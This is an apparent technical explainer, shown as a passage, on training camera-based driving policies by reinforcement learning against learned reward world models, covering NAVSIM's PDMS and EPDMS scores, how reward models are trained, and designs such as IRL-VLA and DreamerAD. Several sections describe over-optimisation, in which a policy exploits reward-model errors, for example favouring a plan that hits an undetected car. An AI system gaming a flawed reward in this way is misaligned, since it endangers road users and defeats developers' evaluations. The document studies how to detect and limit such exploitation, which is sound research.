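# Training a driving policy against a learned reward world model, and how policies exploit the model's errors

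## Driving policies, driving logs and the scores used to train on them

A driving policy is a neural network that turns the images from a car's cameras, together with the car's speed and acceleration, into a plan for the next few seconds of driving. Most driving policies are first trained to imitate human drivers. Developers can then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the network proposes plans, receives a grade for each one, and shifts towards the plans with higher grades. The grades can come from a simulator, but one with realistic camera images is slow to run and costly to build. They can also come from a second neural network trained to predict how good a plan is. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Bosch's research lab in Shanghai, uses such a network and calls it a reward world model. Its predictions are wrong for some plans,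 and a policy trained on them can drift towards plans whose grades are too high.

### What a policy learns from logs

In the usual research set-up the policy receives up to eight camera views, sometimes a point cloud from lidar (a laser range sensor), the car's speed and acceleration, and a rough command: left, straight or right. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, derive the command from the map. They take the point 20 metres ahead on the centre line of the route, and if it lies more than 2 metres to one side, the command is a turn. The output is a trajectory, meaning a path with timing: usually eight positions, each with a heading, half a second apart, so that the plan covers four seconds. In symbols,

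$$\tau = \pi_\theta(s_{\text{sensor}}, s_{\text{ego}}), \qquad \tau = (p_1,\dots,p_8), \qquad p_i = (x_i, y_i, \psi_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with trainable parameters $\theta$, $s_{\text{sensor}}$ the sensor data, $s_{\text{ego}}$ the car's own state, and $p_i$ a position and heading measured from where the car stands when it plans.

The training data are driving logs, which are recordings of human driving that include sensor data, the path the human took, boxes around other road users, and a detailed map. Much of the work on learned rewards uses the nuPlan dataset and OpenScene, a downsampled version of it with 120 hours of driving at two frames per second. Imitation learning treats the human's trajectory as the one right answer at each recorded moment. The policy proposes a trajectory from the sensor data, and training adjusts the network to reduce the distance between that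 trajectory and the human's.

Imitation works well as a start, but it gives the policy no usable score for anything other than what the human driver did. Suppose the human passed a parked van with half a metre to spare. The log shows that this went fine, but not what would have happened if the driver had waited behind the van or passed closer to it. Scoring other trajectories by their distance from the human's doesn't solve this, because one half a metre to the left and one half a metre to the right get the same error, even if one of them scrapes the van. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark that most of this research uses, raises the same objection to distance as a test metric, because it penalises safe trajectories merely for differing from the recording.

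Learning this way causes two further problems. The first is causal confusion, in which the network learns to rely on whatever correlates with the human's path, whether or not it is a reason for driving that way. The easiest correlate to learn is the car's own recent motion. On nuScenes, an older dataset in which about three quarters of the scenes are straight driving, a small network called AD-MLP reached state-of-the-art distance errors without camera input by continuing the motion it started from. The second problem is drift. A policy in a real car makes a small error, the error changes what the cameras record next, and after a few repetitions the car is in a position that no human driver in the log ever occupied. Researchers call a test closed-loop when the policy's actions change its later inputs, and open-loop when they only grade a single plan from a recorded moment. Imitation from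 logs is always open-loop because the policy's actions don't change the recorded inputs.

### Reinforcement learning, and what a simulator costs

Reinforcement learning replaces the one right answer with a grade. At each step the policy receives an observation and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward, which is just a number, comes back. Training raises the expected sum of rewards

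$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody has to have demonstrated an action for it to receive a reward. As Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PerlAD*, argue, this allows developers to train for safety and progress directly, where imitation only minimises a geometric distance to the demonstration.

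The environment therefore has to supply the next observation and the reward. For a policy that drives from cameras, the next observation is a full set of images from a position the recording car was never in. Game engines can draw these images, but the images look different from real ones, so a policy trained on them gets unfamiliar inputs on the road. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead rebuilds real scenes from recordings using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images and can quickly draw it from new viewpoints.

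The policy was first trained by imitation on 2,000 hours of human driving. From these hours, 4,305 short clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision were each rebuilt as a separate environment, and 337 of the environments were kept for testing. During training, many workers run in parallel, each with its own scene. The policy chooses steering and speed for the next half second, a simple vehicle model moves the car, and the environment renders new images from the new position. The policy receives a negative reward if the car hits a moving or static obstacle, strays too far from the human's path, or points too far from the human's heading. Any of these events also ends the run, partly because the rendered images tend to become noisy afterward. The updates alternate between reinforcement learning and imitation, which keeps the driving human-like.

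When this last phase used only imitation steps, the policy had a collision ratio of 0.229 on the test scenes, or about 77 of the 337. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the ratio to 0.143 but raised the average distance from the human's path by 45%. The best of the five mixtures that Gao and colleagues tried, four reinforcement steps to each imitation step, lowered the ratio to 0.089, or about 30 scenes, and raised the distance by only 8%. This is strong evidence that the policy learns something from grades that it does not learn from imitation, at least in these scenes. The test scenes come from the same reconstruction process as the training scenes, so the result does not settle how the policy would perform with real cameras.

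This takes a lot of computing. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025), which used a related splatting method for testing, reports one to two hours of computing per scene. At that rate, RAD's 4,305 clips would take roughly 4,300 to 8,600 machine-hours before any training began. The training system is also awkward because it combines rendering, vehicle dynamics, collision checks and network updates in one loop, passes results through a buffer, and periodically sends fresh copies of the policy to the workers. Other road users in RAD still replay their recorded motion whatever the car does, and RAD renders pedestrians, dimly lit scenes and views that no camera recorded poorly.

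### NAVSIM and the PDM score

NAVSIM doesn't need to render new images because the policy plans only once. It receives one moment from a real driving log and outputs a four-second trajectory. A controller then steers a simulated car along that trajectory, updating ten times a second. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel, determines how the car moves. The score depends on the path the simulated car actually takes, which can differ from the plan if the plan is physically hard to follow. Other road users move as they did in the log and do not react to the simulated car.

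A hand-written program then grades the result from the recorded boxes and the map. Its grade, the Predictive Driver Model Score or PDMS, takes its name from a rule-based planner that used the same formula to choose among its own proposals:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The two factors in front multiply the rest of the score, so a 0 in either makes the whole score 0. NC, for "no at-fault collision", is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it causes one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it causes one with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Since the other cars cannot brake, only some collisions count as the planned car's fault. These are front collisions, collisions with anything stationary, and side collisions while the planned car is in an intersection or straddling lanes. DAC, for "drivable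 area compliance", drops to 0 if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas.

The fraction contains three milder terms. TTC, time to collision, is computed by projecting the car forward at constant speed and heading from every step of the simulation, and is 1 only if every projected collision is more than 0.9 seconds away. EP, ego progress, is the distance the car covers along the route divided by the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover, and can take any value from 0 to 1. PDM-Closed is that same rule-based planner with access to the true positions of all traffic. C, comfort, is 1 if quantities such as acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits taken from human driving.

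Take a careful plan that breaks no rule, rides smoothly, and covers 60% of the distance PDM-Closed would have covered. Its score is

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 1}{12} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 0.83$$

A faster plan that makes full progress but runs into the side of another car at an intersection has an NC of 0, so the whole product is 0, whatever the other terms are. A crash therefore lowers the score far more than caution does, which is roughly what a driving score should do. Most of the terms are also all-or-nothing, so a shift of a few centimetres at the edge of the road can change the score from near 1 to 0.

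Papers report the average score over many scenes, multiplied by 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating this by putting averaged terms into the formula. In *NAVSIM*, the average terms for TransFuser, a standard imitation-trained policy, are 97.7 for NC, 92.8 for DAC, 92.8 for TTC, 79.2 for EP and 100 for comfort. Putting these into the formula gives 80.1, while the true average score is 84.0. The result is too low because a plan that fails one test tends to fail others in the same scene, and using averaged terms counts such failures more than once.

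Scores depend as much on the choice of scenes as on the formula. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that just keeps its speed and heading scores 79, because so much driving is uneventful, and the human drivers score 91. NAVSIM excludes scenes where that trivial plan scored above 80, and scenes where the human scored below 80, which usually meant faulty annotations. This leaves about 103,000 training moments (navtrain) and 12,000 test moments (navtest), on which the trivial plan scores around 22 and the human 95. The best camera-only policies now score about as high as the human. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 on navtest, against 94.8 for the human and 89.1 for PDM-Closed. The human loses points almost entirely on progress.

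### The extended score

Version 2 of NAVSIM uses the Extended PDM Score, EPDMS, which its makers adapted from an earlier score of the same name in the work on Hydra-MDP++, a driving policy. Compared with PDMS, their version adds two gates and a lane-keeping term and rearranges the comfort terms:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

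The careful plan from before, with progress 0.6 and full marks elsewhere, now gets 14/16, or 0.875, since progress makes up a smaller share of the total. The exact tests for the new terms come from Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*:

| New term | Test | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Driving direction (DDC) | Distance driven against traffic within any one second, outside intersections: 1 below 2 m, 0.5 from 2 m to 6 m, otherwise 0 | Gate |
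| Traffic lights (TLC) | 0 if the car enters a zone that a red light closes | Gate |
| Lane keeping (LK) | 0 if the car stays more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for over 2 seconds, outside intersections | Weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | The old comfort test, with 1.5 seconds of the human's earlier motion joined to the front of the plan | Weight 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | 0 if two successive plans differ too much in acceleration, jerk or turning | Weight 2 |

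The program also has a filter that gives the policy full marks for any term on which the human driver's own path scores 0. In one scene from the supplement, a truck hides a traffic light that the annotation wrongly marks as red. Without the filter, every policy that correctly turned right would score 0.

Published version 2 scores are not always comparable, because papers compute them differently. In the full test, the policy plans first from a real recording, then again from pre-rendered images at positions around where the human driver was four seconds later. Positions closer to the end of the first plan get more weight. The final score is the product of the two st
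age scores, which lowers it. In March 2026 the leading entry on this test, called navhard, was PDM-Closed at 56.6. Many papers instead compute EPDMS in one stage on navtest, a practice Cao and colleagues discourage. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier methods at up to 86.0 on that one-stage test. *DriveFuture* (2026) also distinguishes scores from before and after a correction to the human filter. Both PDMS and EPDMS are still in use, and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) presents them as the main metrics of the two versions.

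The one-stage scores are open-loop in the sense used above, because the policy never has to deal with the consequences of its plan, although some papers call these scores closed-loop metrics because a controller drives the simulated car. They are still much better open-loop scores than distance to the human path. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through both a reduced EPDMS and nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. Their two-stage score correlated with the closed-loop result at 0.89 and the one-stage version at 0.83, while distance errors showed almost no relation to it. A correlation across planners of very different quality is weaker evidence that a score can show whether one policy improved during training, because the differences are then small and training optimizes the score itself.

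### Three layers

A learned grader is useful even though a program can grade any trajectory in a logged scene, because the program needs annotated traffic and a detailed map, which most recorded driving lacks. The program also runs on CPUs, while the policy trains on GPUs. Li and colleagues scored 8,192 candidate trajectories for every scene in navtrain, about 840 million gradings, which took about a day on 32 machines. That is acceptable once, before training, but inconvenient inside a training loop, where the policy keeps producing new trajectories. A neural network trained on such gradings can run alongside the policy and needs only the sensor data and the trajectory.

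The price is another layer of approximation. At the bottom is the driving people actually want: safe, lawful, considerate, and reasonably quick. Above it sits the rule score, such as PDMS or EPDMS, which approximates good driving with a handful of tests. On top is the learned score, a reward model's prediction of the rule score. Write $U(\tau)$ for the true quality of a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ for its rule score and $\hat{R}(\tau)$ for its learned score. Then

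$$\hat{R}(\tau) - U(\tau) = \underbrace{\big(\hat{R}(\tau) - R(\tau)\big)}_{\text{error of the reward model}} + \underbrace{\big(R(\tau) - U(\tau)\big)}_{\text{error of the scoring rule}}$$

Nobody can write down $U$, so this can't be calculated in practice, but it separates two kinds of mistake that need different remedies. The first is in PDMS itself. It has no term for stop signs, so a plan that runs one can get full marks, and a reward model that reproduces PDMS perfectly will give it the same score. The second is in the reward model's prediction of PDMS. For example, the model may fail to detect a dark car at the roadside and predict a high score for a trajectory that goes through it, when the PDMS program, which uses the car's annotated box, would have given 0. Jiang and colleagues describe a learned reward model as "prone to approximation errors".

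An error in the reward model does no harm on a trajectory that the policy never proposes. But training changes which trajectories the policy proposes, and it favours high learned scores even when an error makes them high. Suppose the policy at first favours the careful plan, which has a rule score of 0.83 and a learned score of 0.82. A nearby plan clips the unnoticed car and has a rule score of 0, but its learned score is 0.95. The learned score is the only measure available during training, so switching to the second plan counts as an improvement. This is called over-optimisation, which means continued optimisation that raises the learned score while the rule score, or the actual driving, gets worse. Anyone with annotated logs can detect a fall in the rule score by running the scoring program, but the program can't reveal the problem when the rule score rises as well and only the driving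 gets worse.

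## How a reward model is trained on scored trajectories

Each training example for a reward model combines the sensor data from one recorded moment, a trajectory, and the scoring program's grades for that trajectory. The log contains only one trajectory per scene, the one the human drove. The others must come from another source, and because nobody drove them, their grades come entirely from the scoring program.

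IRL-VLA still needs a simulator, although a simple one that draws no images. The simulator grades a large collection of trajectories in advance, and the reward model learns to reproduce the grades. While the policy trains, the reward model runs in place of the simulator. Jiang and colleagues see one advantage in no longer having to balance sampling speed against simulator speed on a mixed set of machines.

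Developers train the reward model after the imitation stage and before reinforcement learning starts, so its training examples reflect the trajectories the policy proposed at that point. The three-stage recipe has no step that corrects the reward model if the policy later proposes quite different trajectories.

### Where the trajectories come from

The training examples need to include plenty of bad trajectories, preferably bad in different ways, because a network shown almost only good driving could get a low error by predicting high scores for everything. IRL-VLA gets bad trajectories from three sources.

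One source of trajectories is the policy itself, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a trajectory over a series of denoising steps. IRL-VLA records the trajectory after every step. The early versions are mostly noise and the late ones are nearly finished plans, so a single run produces trajectories of varying quality for the same scene.

More trajectories come from human driving in the rest of the dataset. K-means clustering sorts the recorded trajectories into K groups of similar ones and represents each group by its average. IRL-VLA uses values of K from 32 to 8,192. With 32 groups, the averages are coarse patterns, something like "sharp left" or "straight on, slowly", while with 8,192 many of them differ only slightly. Each is a plausible manoeuvre somewhere, but it may not suit the current scene. For example, a sharp left is fine at an intersection but scores 0 for drivable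 area on a bridge.

IRL-VLA also starts the car from several shifted poses in each scene. Human drivers are seldom badly placed in their lane, so the logs contain few examples of good or bad plans from such positions. The scoring program can grade these plans because it works from bounding boxes and a map.

Examples of bad driving can also come from a simulator, where crashes do no real damage. *ReSim* (2025) trains its reward module on simulated driving that includes hazardous mistakes, then applies it to predicted video of real scenes. The training images therefore differ from the test images, and *ReSim* relies on general-purpose visual features to compensate.

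### From camera images to eight grades

IRL-VLA's reward model first converts the camera images into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid seen from above in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing that patch of the scene. The policy has a map of this kind too, and according to Jiang and colleagues the policy's map has 128 by 128 cells covering 64 by 64 metres, or half a metre per cell. The reward model then looks up the map's features at the positions the trajectory passes through. A small network, called a head, turns these features into a prediction for one sub-score, and there is a separate head for each of eight sub-scores. Leaving out details, the prediction for sub-score $m$ is

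$$\hat r_m(\tau) = h_m\big(B(x_1,y_1),\dots,B(x_8,y_8)\big)$$

where $B(x_i,y_i)$ stands for the map's features at the $i$-th waypoint and $h_m$ is the head.

Reading the map along the path saves compute, since one map works for any number of trajectories in the same scene. But the map describes the present, and the car reaches the last waypoint four seconds from now. A cyclist who will be at that spot by then is somewhere else now. The model doesn't compute motion explicitly, so the features have to include some information about where things are heading.

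The training loss depends on which values a sub-score can take. The Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, documentation from an open-source driving project, lists these values, and IRL-VLA matches a loss to each kind:

| Sub-scores | Possible labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area, traffic lights, time to collision, lane keeping, history comfort | 0 or 1 | Binary cross-entropy |
| No at-fault collision, driving direction | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Cross-entropy over three classes |
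| Ego progress | Anything from 0 to 1 | Squared error |

Binary cross-entropy treats the prediction as a probability. If the head predicts 0.9 for drivable area and the label is 1, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. If the label is 0, the loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$, about 22 times as much. A prediction of 0.7 therefore means an estimated 70% chance that the car stays on the road, not the degree to which it does. Near the kerb, where a few centimetres can change the label, a model that can't resolve differences that small minimizes its expected loss by predicting a value between 0 and 1. The learned score then changes gradually where the rule score jumps, so a plan that goes just over the edge can still score fairly well.

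### A loose use of "inverse reinforcement learning"

The IRL in IRL-VLA stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which normally means something else. In reinforcement learning the reward is given and the behaviour is unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, such as human driving, and looks for a reward that would explain it. In its simplest form it looks for an $R$ under which the human does at least as well as any other policy:

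$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{human}}}[R(\tau)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Many rewards satisfy this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so practical methods add assumptions. A common one is that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, so they are more likely to choose better trajectories but sometimes choose worse ones.

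IRL-VLA trains its reward model by ordinary supervised learning. The reward is EPDMS, which an existing program computes, so there is no unknown reward to infer. The network learns to reproduce the program's output, and the program also labels the human driver's trajectory.

If every driver in the logs stops at stop signs, a method that infers rewards from behaviour could in principle learn that stopping there is good. IRL-VLA's reward model can't, because stop signs don't affect its labels. Jiang and colleagues also compare their method to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a trained model supplies the reward. That description is closer, although the feedback ultimately comes from a hand-written program.

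### The missing ninth grade

The reward model predicts eight of the nine EPDMS sub-scores. It leaves out extended comfort, which compares two successive plans, so it can't be scored by a model that receives one trajectory at a time.

Leaving extended comfort out of the reward is reasonable, but it means a policy can switch between braking and accelerating every half second, and each plan can still get full marks. In IRL-VLA's own tests, extended comfort fell from 76.0 before reinforcement learning to 72.4 after it, while the total score rose slightly. The missing term is a likely cause. But the no-collision score also fell, from 98.3 to 96.9, even though the reward includes it, so the missing term can't fully explain the lower scores.

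Other developers have kept the ninth sub-score, extended comfort. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains nine small transformer networks, one per sub-score. Its reward model is a scorer, meaning that it picks one of several candidate trajectories while the car is driving.

### Adding where the scoring rule multiplies

Eight predictions still have to become one reward. In EPDMS the four gates multiply the rest of the score, but the IRL-VLA paper prints the reward as a weighted sum of all the predicted sub-scores:

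$$\hat R_{\text{sum}}(\tau) = \sum_m w_m\,\hat r_m(\tau)$$

If the terms are summed, a collision lowers the plan's score by an amount that depends on the gates' weights, and the remaining terms still count. EPDMS provides no such weights because its gates are multipliers. The 1 next to each gate in the table of weights in *Driving on Registers* is an exponent in the product rather than a weight in a sum.

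Suppose the reward model correctly predicts every sub-score for two plans at an intersection where another car is crossing. One plan drives on smoothly and hits the car. The other brakes much harder than necessary and stops early, which breaks no rule but scores zero on progress and comfort. The table uses the EPDMS weights for the non-gate terms, leaves out extended comfort, and divides each weighted sum by its maximum.

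| | Plan that hits the car | Plan that stops early |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0 | 1 |
| Other three gates | 1 each | 1 each |
| Time to collision (weight 5) | 0 | 1 |
| Ego progress (weight 5) | 1 | 0 |
| Lane keeping (weight 2) | 1 | 1 |
| History comfort (weight 2) | 1 | 0 |
| **Gated product** | **0** | **7/14 = 0.50** |
| **Sum, each gate weighted 1** | **12/18 = 0.67** | **11/18 = 0.61** |
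| **Sum, each gate weighted 5** | **24/34 = 0.71** | **27/34 = 0.79** |

With a weight of 1 per gate, the sum ranks the crash above the early stop. The predictions are all correct, so a more accurate reward model would not help. With a weight of $w$ per gate, the crash earns $3w+9$ points and the early stop earns $4w+7$, so the early stop scores higher only when $w$ is above 2. For a plan that scores 0 on a gate never to beat one that passes all four, $w$ must exceed 14, the combined weight of everything else. Even then, the failing plan can score up to 80% of the maximum, whereas the product would give it zero.

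A sum still has two advantages. First, it can rank plans that all fail. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rare, demanding scenes where every action the policy tries gets a driving score of 0. When all the scores are equal, the policy gets no signal about which actions to prefer. A sum still separates a plan that leaves the road from one that leaves the road and also hits a tree. Second, a sum limits the damage from a single bad prediction. If the collision head predicts 0.95 where the right answer is 0, the gated product can be wrong by as much as 0.95, while a sum with gate weights of 1 is wrong by about 0.05. The drawback is that this sum also changes very little when the head correctly predicts a collision.

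It is unclear whether the trained system used the sum. Elsewhere the paper describes the reward as based on EPDMS, which could mean the full formula with its gates, and the printed equation may be shorthand for that. The supplement to Jiang and colleagues' CVPR 2026 version gives the gated formula, but as the test metric, and their project page has no code that would settle the question. Multiplying is feasible with learned predictions, since *Driving on Registers* and the nine-network scorer both do it.

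### Which trajectories teach a scorer most

IRL-VLA uses its three sources to get varied trajectories. Li and colleagues study more narrowly which extra training trajectories help a scorer choose better among a fixed planner's proposals. They argue that a competent planner proposes too few trajectories close to the line between passing and failing. Failures are fairly common on the training scenes, where 16.6% of proposals from DiffusionDrive and 8.4% of those from MeanFuser, the two planners they test, fail the collision gate. But the proposals in a scene overlap heavily, and the scorer learns little about where the line is from a proposal that fails by three metres.

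Their remedy is to push the human's trajectory towards a violation in measured steps. A lateral version moves the path sideways towards the nearest edge of the drivable area. A longitudinal version moves the car further along its own path towards the vehicle ahead. In both, the shift is zero at the car's current position and grows smoothly over the first ten metres, so the car drifts off course instead of jumping.

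The size of the lateral steps depends on how much room the human left. If the nearest corner of the car stayed 1 metre inside the edge, the four targets are 0.30 metres inside it and 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60 metres outside. If the human left 3 metres, the targets are 0.80 metres inside and 0.30, 0.75 and 1.40 metres outside. In every scene, the longitudinal targets are a gap of half a metre to the vehicle ahead and overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 metres. Each set has one near miss and three violations of increasing size.

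These distances have to be measured in a simulator, because NAVSIM's controller can smooth away a planned excursion of a few centimetres. The procedure simulates a range of shifts, measures the resulting margins, and searches for the smallest shift that reaches each target. It skips a scene if the planner's longest proposal is less than half a metre longer than the human's path, because the altered trajectory would then be unlike anything the planner produces.

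For every sub-score except progress, Li and colleagues also make the loss focus on hard cases by using a focal loss, $-(1-p)^2\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the scorer gives to the correct label. A badly misjudged example with $p=0.1$ adds about 14,500 times as much to this loss as an easy one with $p=0.95$, compared with about 45 times as much under plain cross-entropy.

Both planners stayed frozen during the tests, and only the scorer changed. The table shows one-stage EPDMS on the 12,146 navtest scenes. The three scorer rows are averages over three training runs.

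| Who chooses the trajectory | DiffusionDrive (20 candidates) | MeanFuser (8 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The planner itself | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Scorer trained on the planner's proposals | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| Same, plus random extra samples | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| Same, plus designed samples | 90.05 | 90.41 |
| Best candidate in every scene | 95.87 | 94.33 |

Comparing the designed samples with an equal number of random ones separates the effect of the design from the effect of more data. On DiffusionDrive, the random samples add almost nothing, while the designed ones add 0.34. The result is less clear on MeanFuser, where random samples already account for about a third of the gain. The differences are larger than the variation between training runs, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Designed samples close only 6 to 7% of the gap between the plain scorer and the best available candidate,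 so most scorer errors evidently have a cause other than a shortage of near misses in training.

As expected from the design, lateral samples alone produce the whole improvement in drivable-area compliance, and longitudinal samples alone produce nearly all of the improvement in collisions. With both types of sample, the share of MeanFuser scenes in which the scorer picks a plan that fails a gate drops from 3.70% to 3.35%, or from about 449 scenes to 407. Progress and lane keeping get slightly worse with both planners.

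It is less clear how far this carries over to a reward world model. A scorer chooses among 8 or 20 candidates from a fixed planner, and the designed samples are deliberately kept close to that planner's proposals. In reinforcement learning the policy changes, and after enough updates its plans may lie far from both the human's path and the original proposals. Near misses around the human's path would make the reward model more accurate in that region, but perhaps not elsewhere. IRL-VLA's broader collection looks better suited to a changing policy, but nobody has compared the two approaches on that task.

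### Limits of the labels and of the model

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that EPDMS consists of hand-designed rules of thumb, and so differs from what passengers and other road users would prefer. A plan can pass every comfort test and still feel unpleasant to passengers or seem rude to a driver waiting to merge. They leave rewards based on human feedback to future work.

*DriveReward* (2026) describes a reward model that also grades whether a plan follows the navigation command and whether it is legal. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, reinforcement learning on the true PDMS gave a driving score of 55.0, and adding the two predicted grades raised it to 57.1. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions, so the extra grades seem to have captured something that PDMS misses.

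The other limitation is that the reward model grades a trajectory but does not predict how the scene will change, and the policy is never trained on the situations its own decisions lead to. It therefore gets little training in recovering from small errors that accumulate, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it still has part of the drift problem of imitation learning. Their failure cases include synthetic scenes in which the car starts in the oncoming lane and none of the trajectories returns it to the correct side.

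## Reward models that predict the next few seconds of traffic

IRL-VLA's reward model has to judge from a map of the present whether the car will hit a cyclist three seconds from now. Another design divides this job between two networks. A world model predicts how the scene will evolve if the car follows a given trajectory, and a reward head grades the trajectory on the basis of that prediction:

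$$\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_K = M(o,\tau), \qquad \hat R(\tau) = g(\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_K,\tau)$$

Here $o$ is the sensor data, $M$ the world model, $\hat s_k$ the predicted scene at step $k$, and $g$ the reward head. IRL-VLA has a counterpart to $g$ but no $M$. The predicted scene can be a series of camera images, a 3D grid, a bird's-eye-view map, or the internal features from which a network could produce any of these.

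Predicting traffic makes it easier to check for collisions, but the learned score then depends on two networks, the world model and the reward head, and either can be wrong. If the world model predicts an empty road where there will be a truck, even a perfect reward head gives a high score to a plan that hits the truck.

### What prediction adds to a scorer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, measured how much prediction helps. Their system, WoTE, predicts a future for each of 256 candidate trajectories while the car is driving, scores them and picks the best. To keep this fast, it predicts a coarse bird's-eye-view map of 8 by 8 cells instead of images, first for two seconds ahead and then for four. The whole system takes 18.7 milliseconds on one GPU.

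A log contains only one future per scene, so the world model can't learn from it what would follow from the other 255 candidates. WoTE gets those futures from the nuPlan simulator, which produces a labelled map of roads, vehicles and pedestrians for each candidate, along with the grades.

In a shortened training run, the policy without a scorer had a PDMS of 81.0. A scorer that used only the present scene raised this to 83.2, and adding the predicted maps raised it to 85.6. Predicting four seconds ahead in a single step gave only 84.0. Prediction clearly helps, but perhaps not mainly by anticipating traffic, because the largest improvement was in drivable-area compliance (from 92.9 to 94.7), which depends on fixed road edges. Some of the gain may come from the extra training signal in the simulator's maps.

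*WPT* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model only in training. A large teacher policy proposes several trajectories, the world model predicts the future scene, and a reward model picks the best trajectory. A smaller student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's internal planning features and its best-graded trajectories. The student runs up to 4.9 times as fast and drives without the teacher or the world model, but it can still inherit the prediction errors that shaped the teacher's choices.

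### One-step prediction in DreamerAD

*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted futures to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. It starts from Epona, a diffusion network that predicts both driving video and a trajectory for the car. Epona takes about two seconds to produce each frame, using 100 denoising steps. A four-second trajectory at two frames per second therefore takes about 16 seconds to compute, and reinforcement learning has to grade many trajectories in every scene.

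DreamerAD cuts the 100 steps to one. At each step, a diffusion network of this type outputs a velocity, which is the direction and distance to move from the noise towards the finished frame. Yang and colleagues also give the network the step size $d$ as an input. For the smallest step, it learns the velocity from real frames. For every larger step, its target is the average of two of its own half-size steps:

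$$v_{\text{target}}(x, d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v_1 + v_2\big)$$

where $v_1$ is its output at the starting point $x$ for a step of $d/2$, and $v_2$ its output at the point where that half-step ends. A step of two units thus learns to land where two steps of one unit would, a step of four learns from steps of two, and so on up to a single step that covers the whole distance.

One frame now takes 0.03 seconds, or about a quarter of a second for the eight frames. The faster model seems accurate enough for training policies, since those trained with 16, 4 and 1 steps per frame scored 87.7, 87.8 and 87.7 EPDMS. The reward head takes the network's internal features as input, so training doesn't require generating images, but developers can still decode the features into images to inspect the model's predictions.

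### Sixty-four grades per trajectory

The reward head learns from trajectories that the NAVSIM scoring program has graded. Yang and colleagues start with a vocabulary of 8,192 trajectories and keep only those whose end point is within 10 metres of the human driver's along the road, 5 metres to the side and 20 degrees in heading. They sort these by sideways distance and take 256 at equal intervals, so the set includes both small and large deviations. They limit the deviations because the world model learned from near-expert driving and tends to hallucinate, predicting scenes with no basis in the input, when a trajectory departs far from such driving.

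Trajectories within these limits can still be dangerous. Ten metres is enough to run into the back of the car ahead, and 5 metres is more than the width of a lane. Dangerous trajectories are useful for the reward head, which needs examples of bad driving, but the world model then has to predict the outcomes of crashes that are rare in its training data.

The program grades each trajectory eight times, over the first half second, the first second, and so on up to four seconds. It gives eight sub-scores each time, so every trajectory gets 64 labels. As in IRL-VLA, the sub-scores leave out extended comfort. If a plan hits a parked car after 3.2 seconds, a single grade for the whole plan would be 0, the same as for a plan that crashes immediately. The eight grades show that the plan was fine for three seconds and failed in the next half second.

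The eight sub-scores still have to become one reward, and DreamerAD does this with logarithms. At each horizon $t$, leaving out details,

$$\hat R_t(\tau) = \sum_{i \in \text{gates}} w_i \log \hat r_{i,t} \;+\; \log \sum_{j \in \text{others}} w_j\, \hat r_{j,t}$$

and the final reward is a weighted sum over the eight horizons. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this keeps the gates of EPDMS, which IRL-VLA's printed sum does not.

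The earlier intersection example, where one plan hits a crossing car and the other stops too early, shows the difference. Suppose every gate has a weight of 1, the other terms use the EPDMS weights divided by their total, and there is a single horizon. If the model gives the crashing plan a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, that plan's reward is $\ln 0.01 + \ln(9/14) \approx -5.0$. The early stop's reward is much higher, at $\ln(7/14) \approx -0.7$.

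But if the world model wrongly predicts that the other car will be gone, the reward head might give a 95% chance of no collision and a perfect score for time to collision. The crash would then score $\ln 0.95 \approx -0.05$ and win. The logarithms penalise a collision heavily only if the model predicts it.

### What DreamerAD gains, and from which parts

During reinforcement learning, the policy proposes a trajectory, and DreamerAD draws a group of similar ones from its vocabulary of smooth, precomputed trajectories. The reward model grades only this group, and the update makes the better trajectories more likely.

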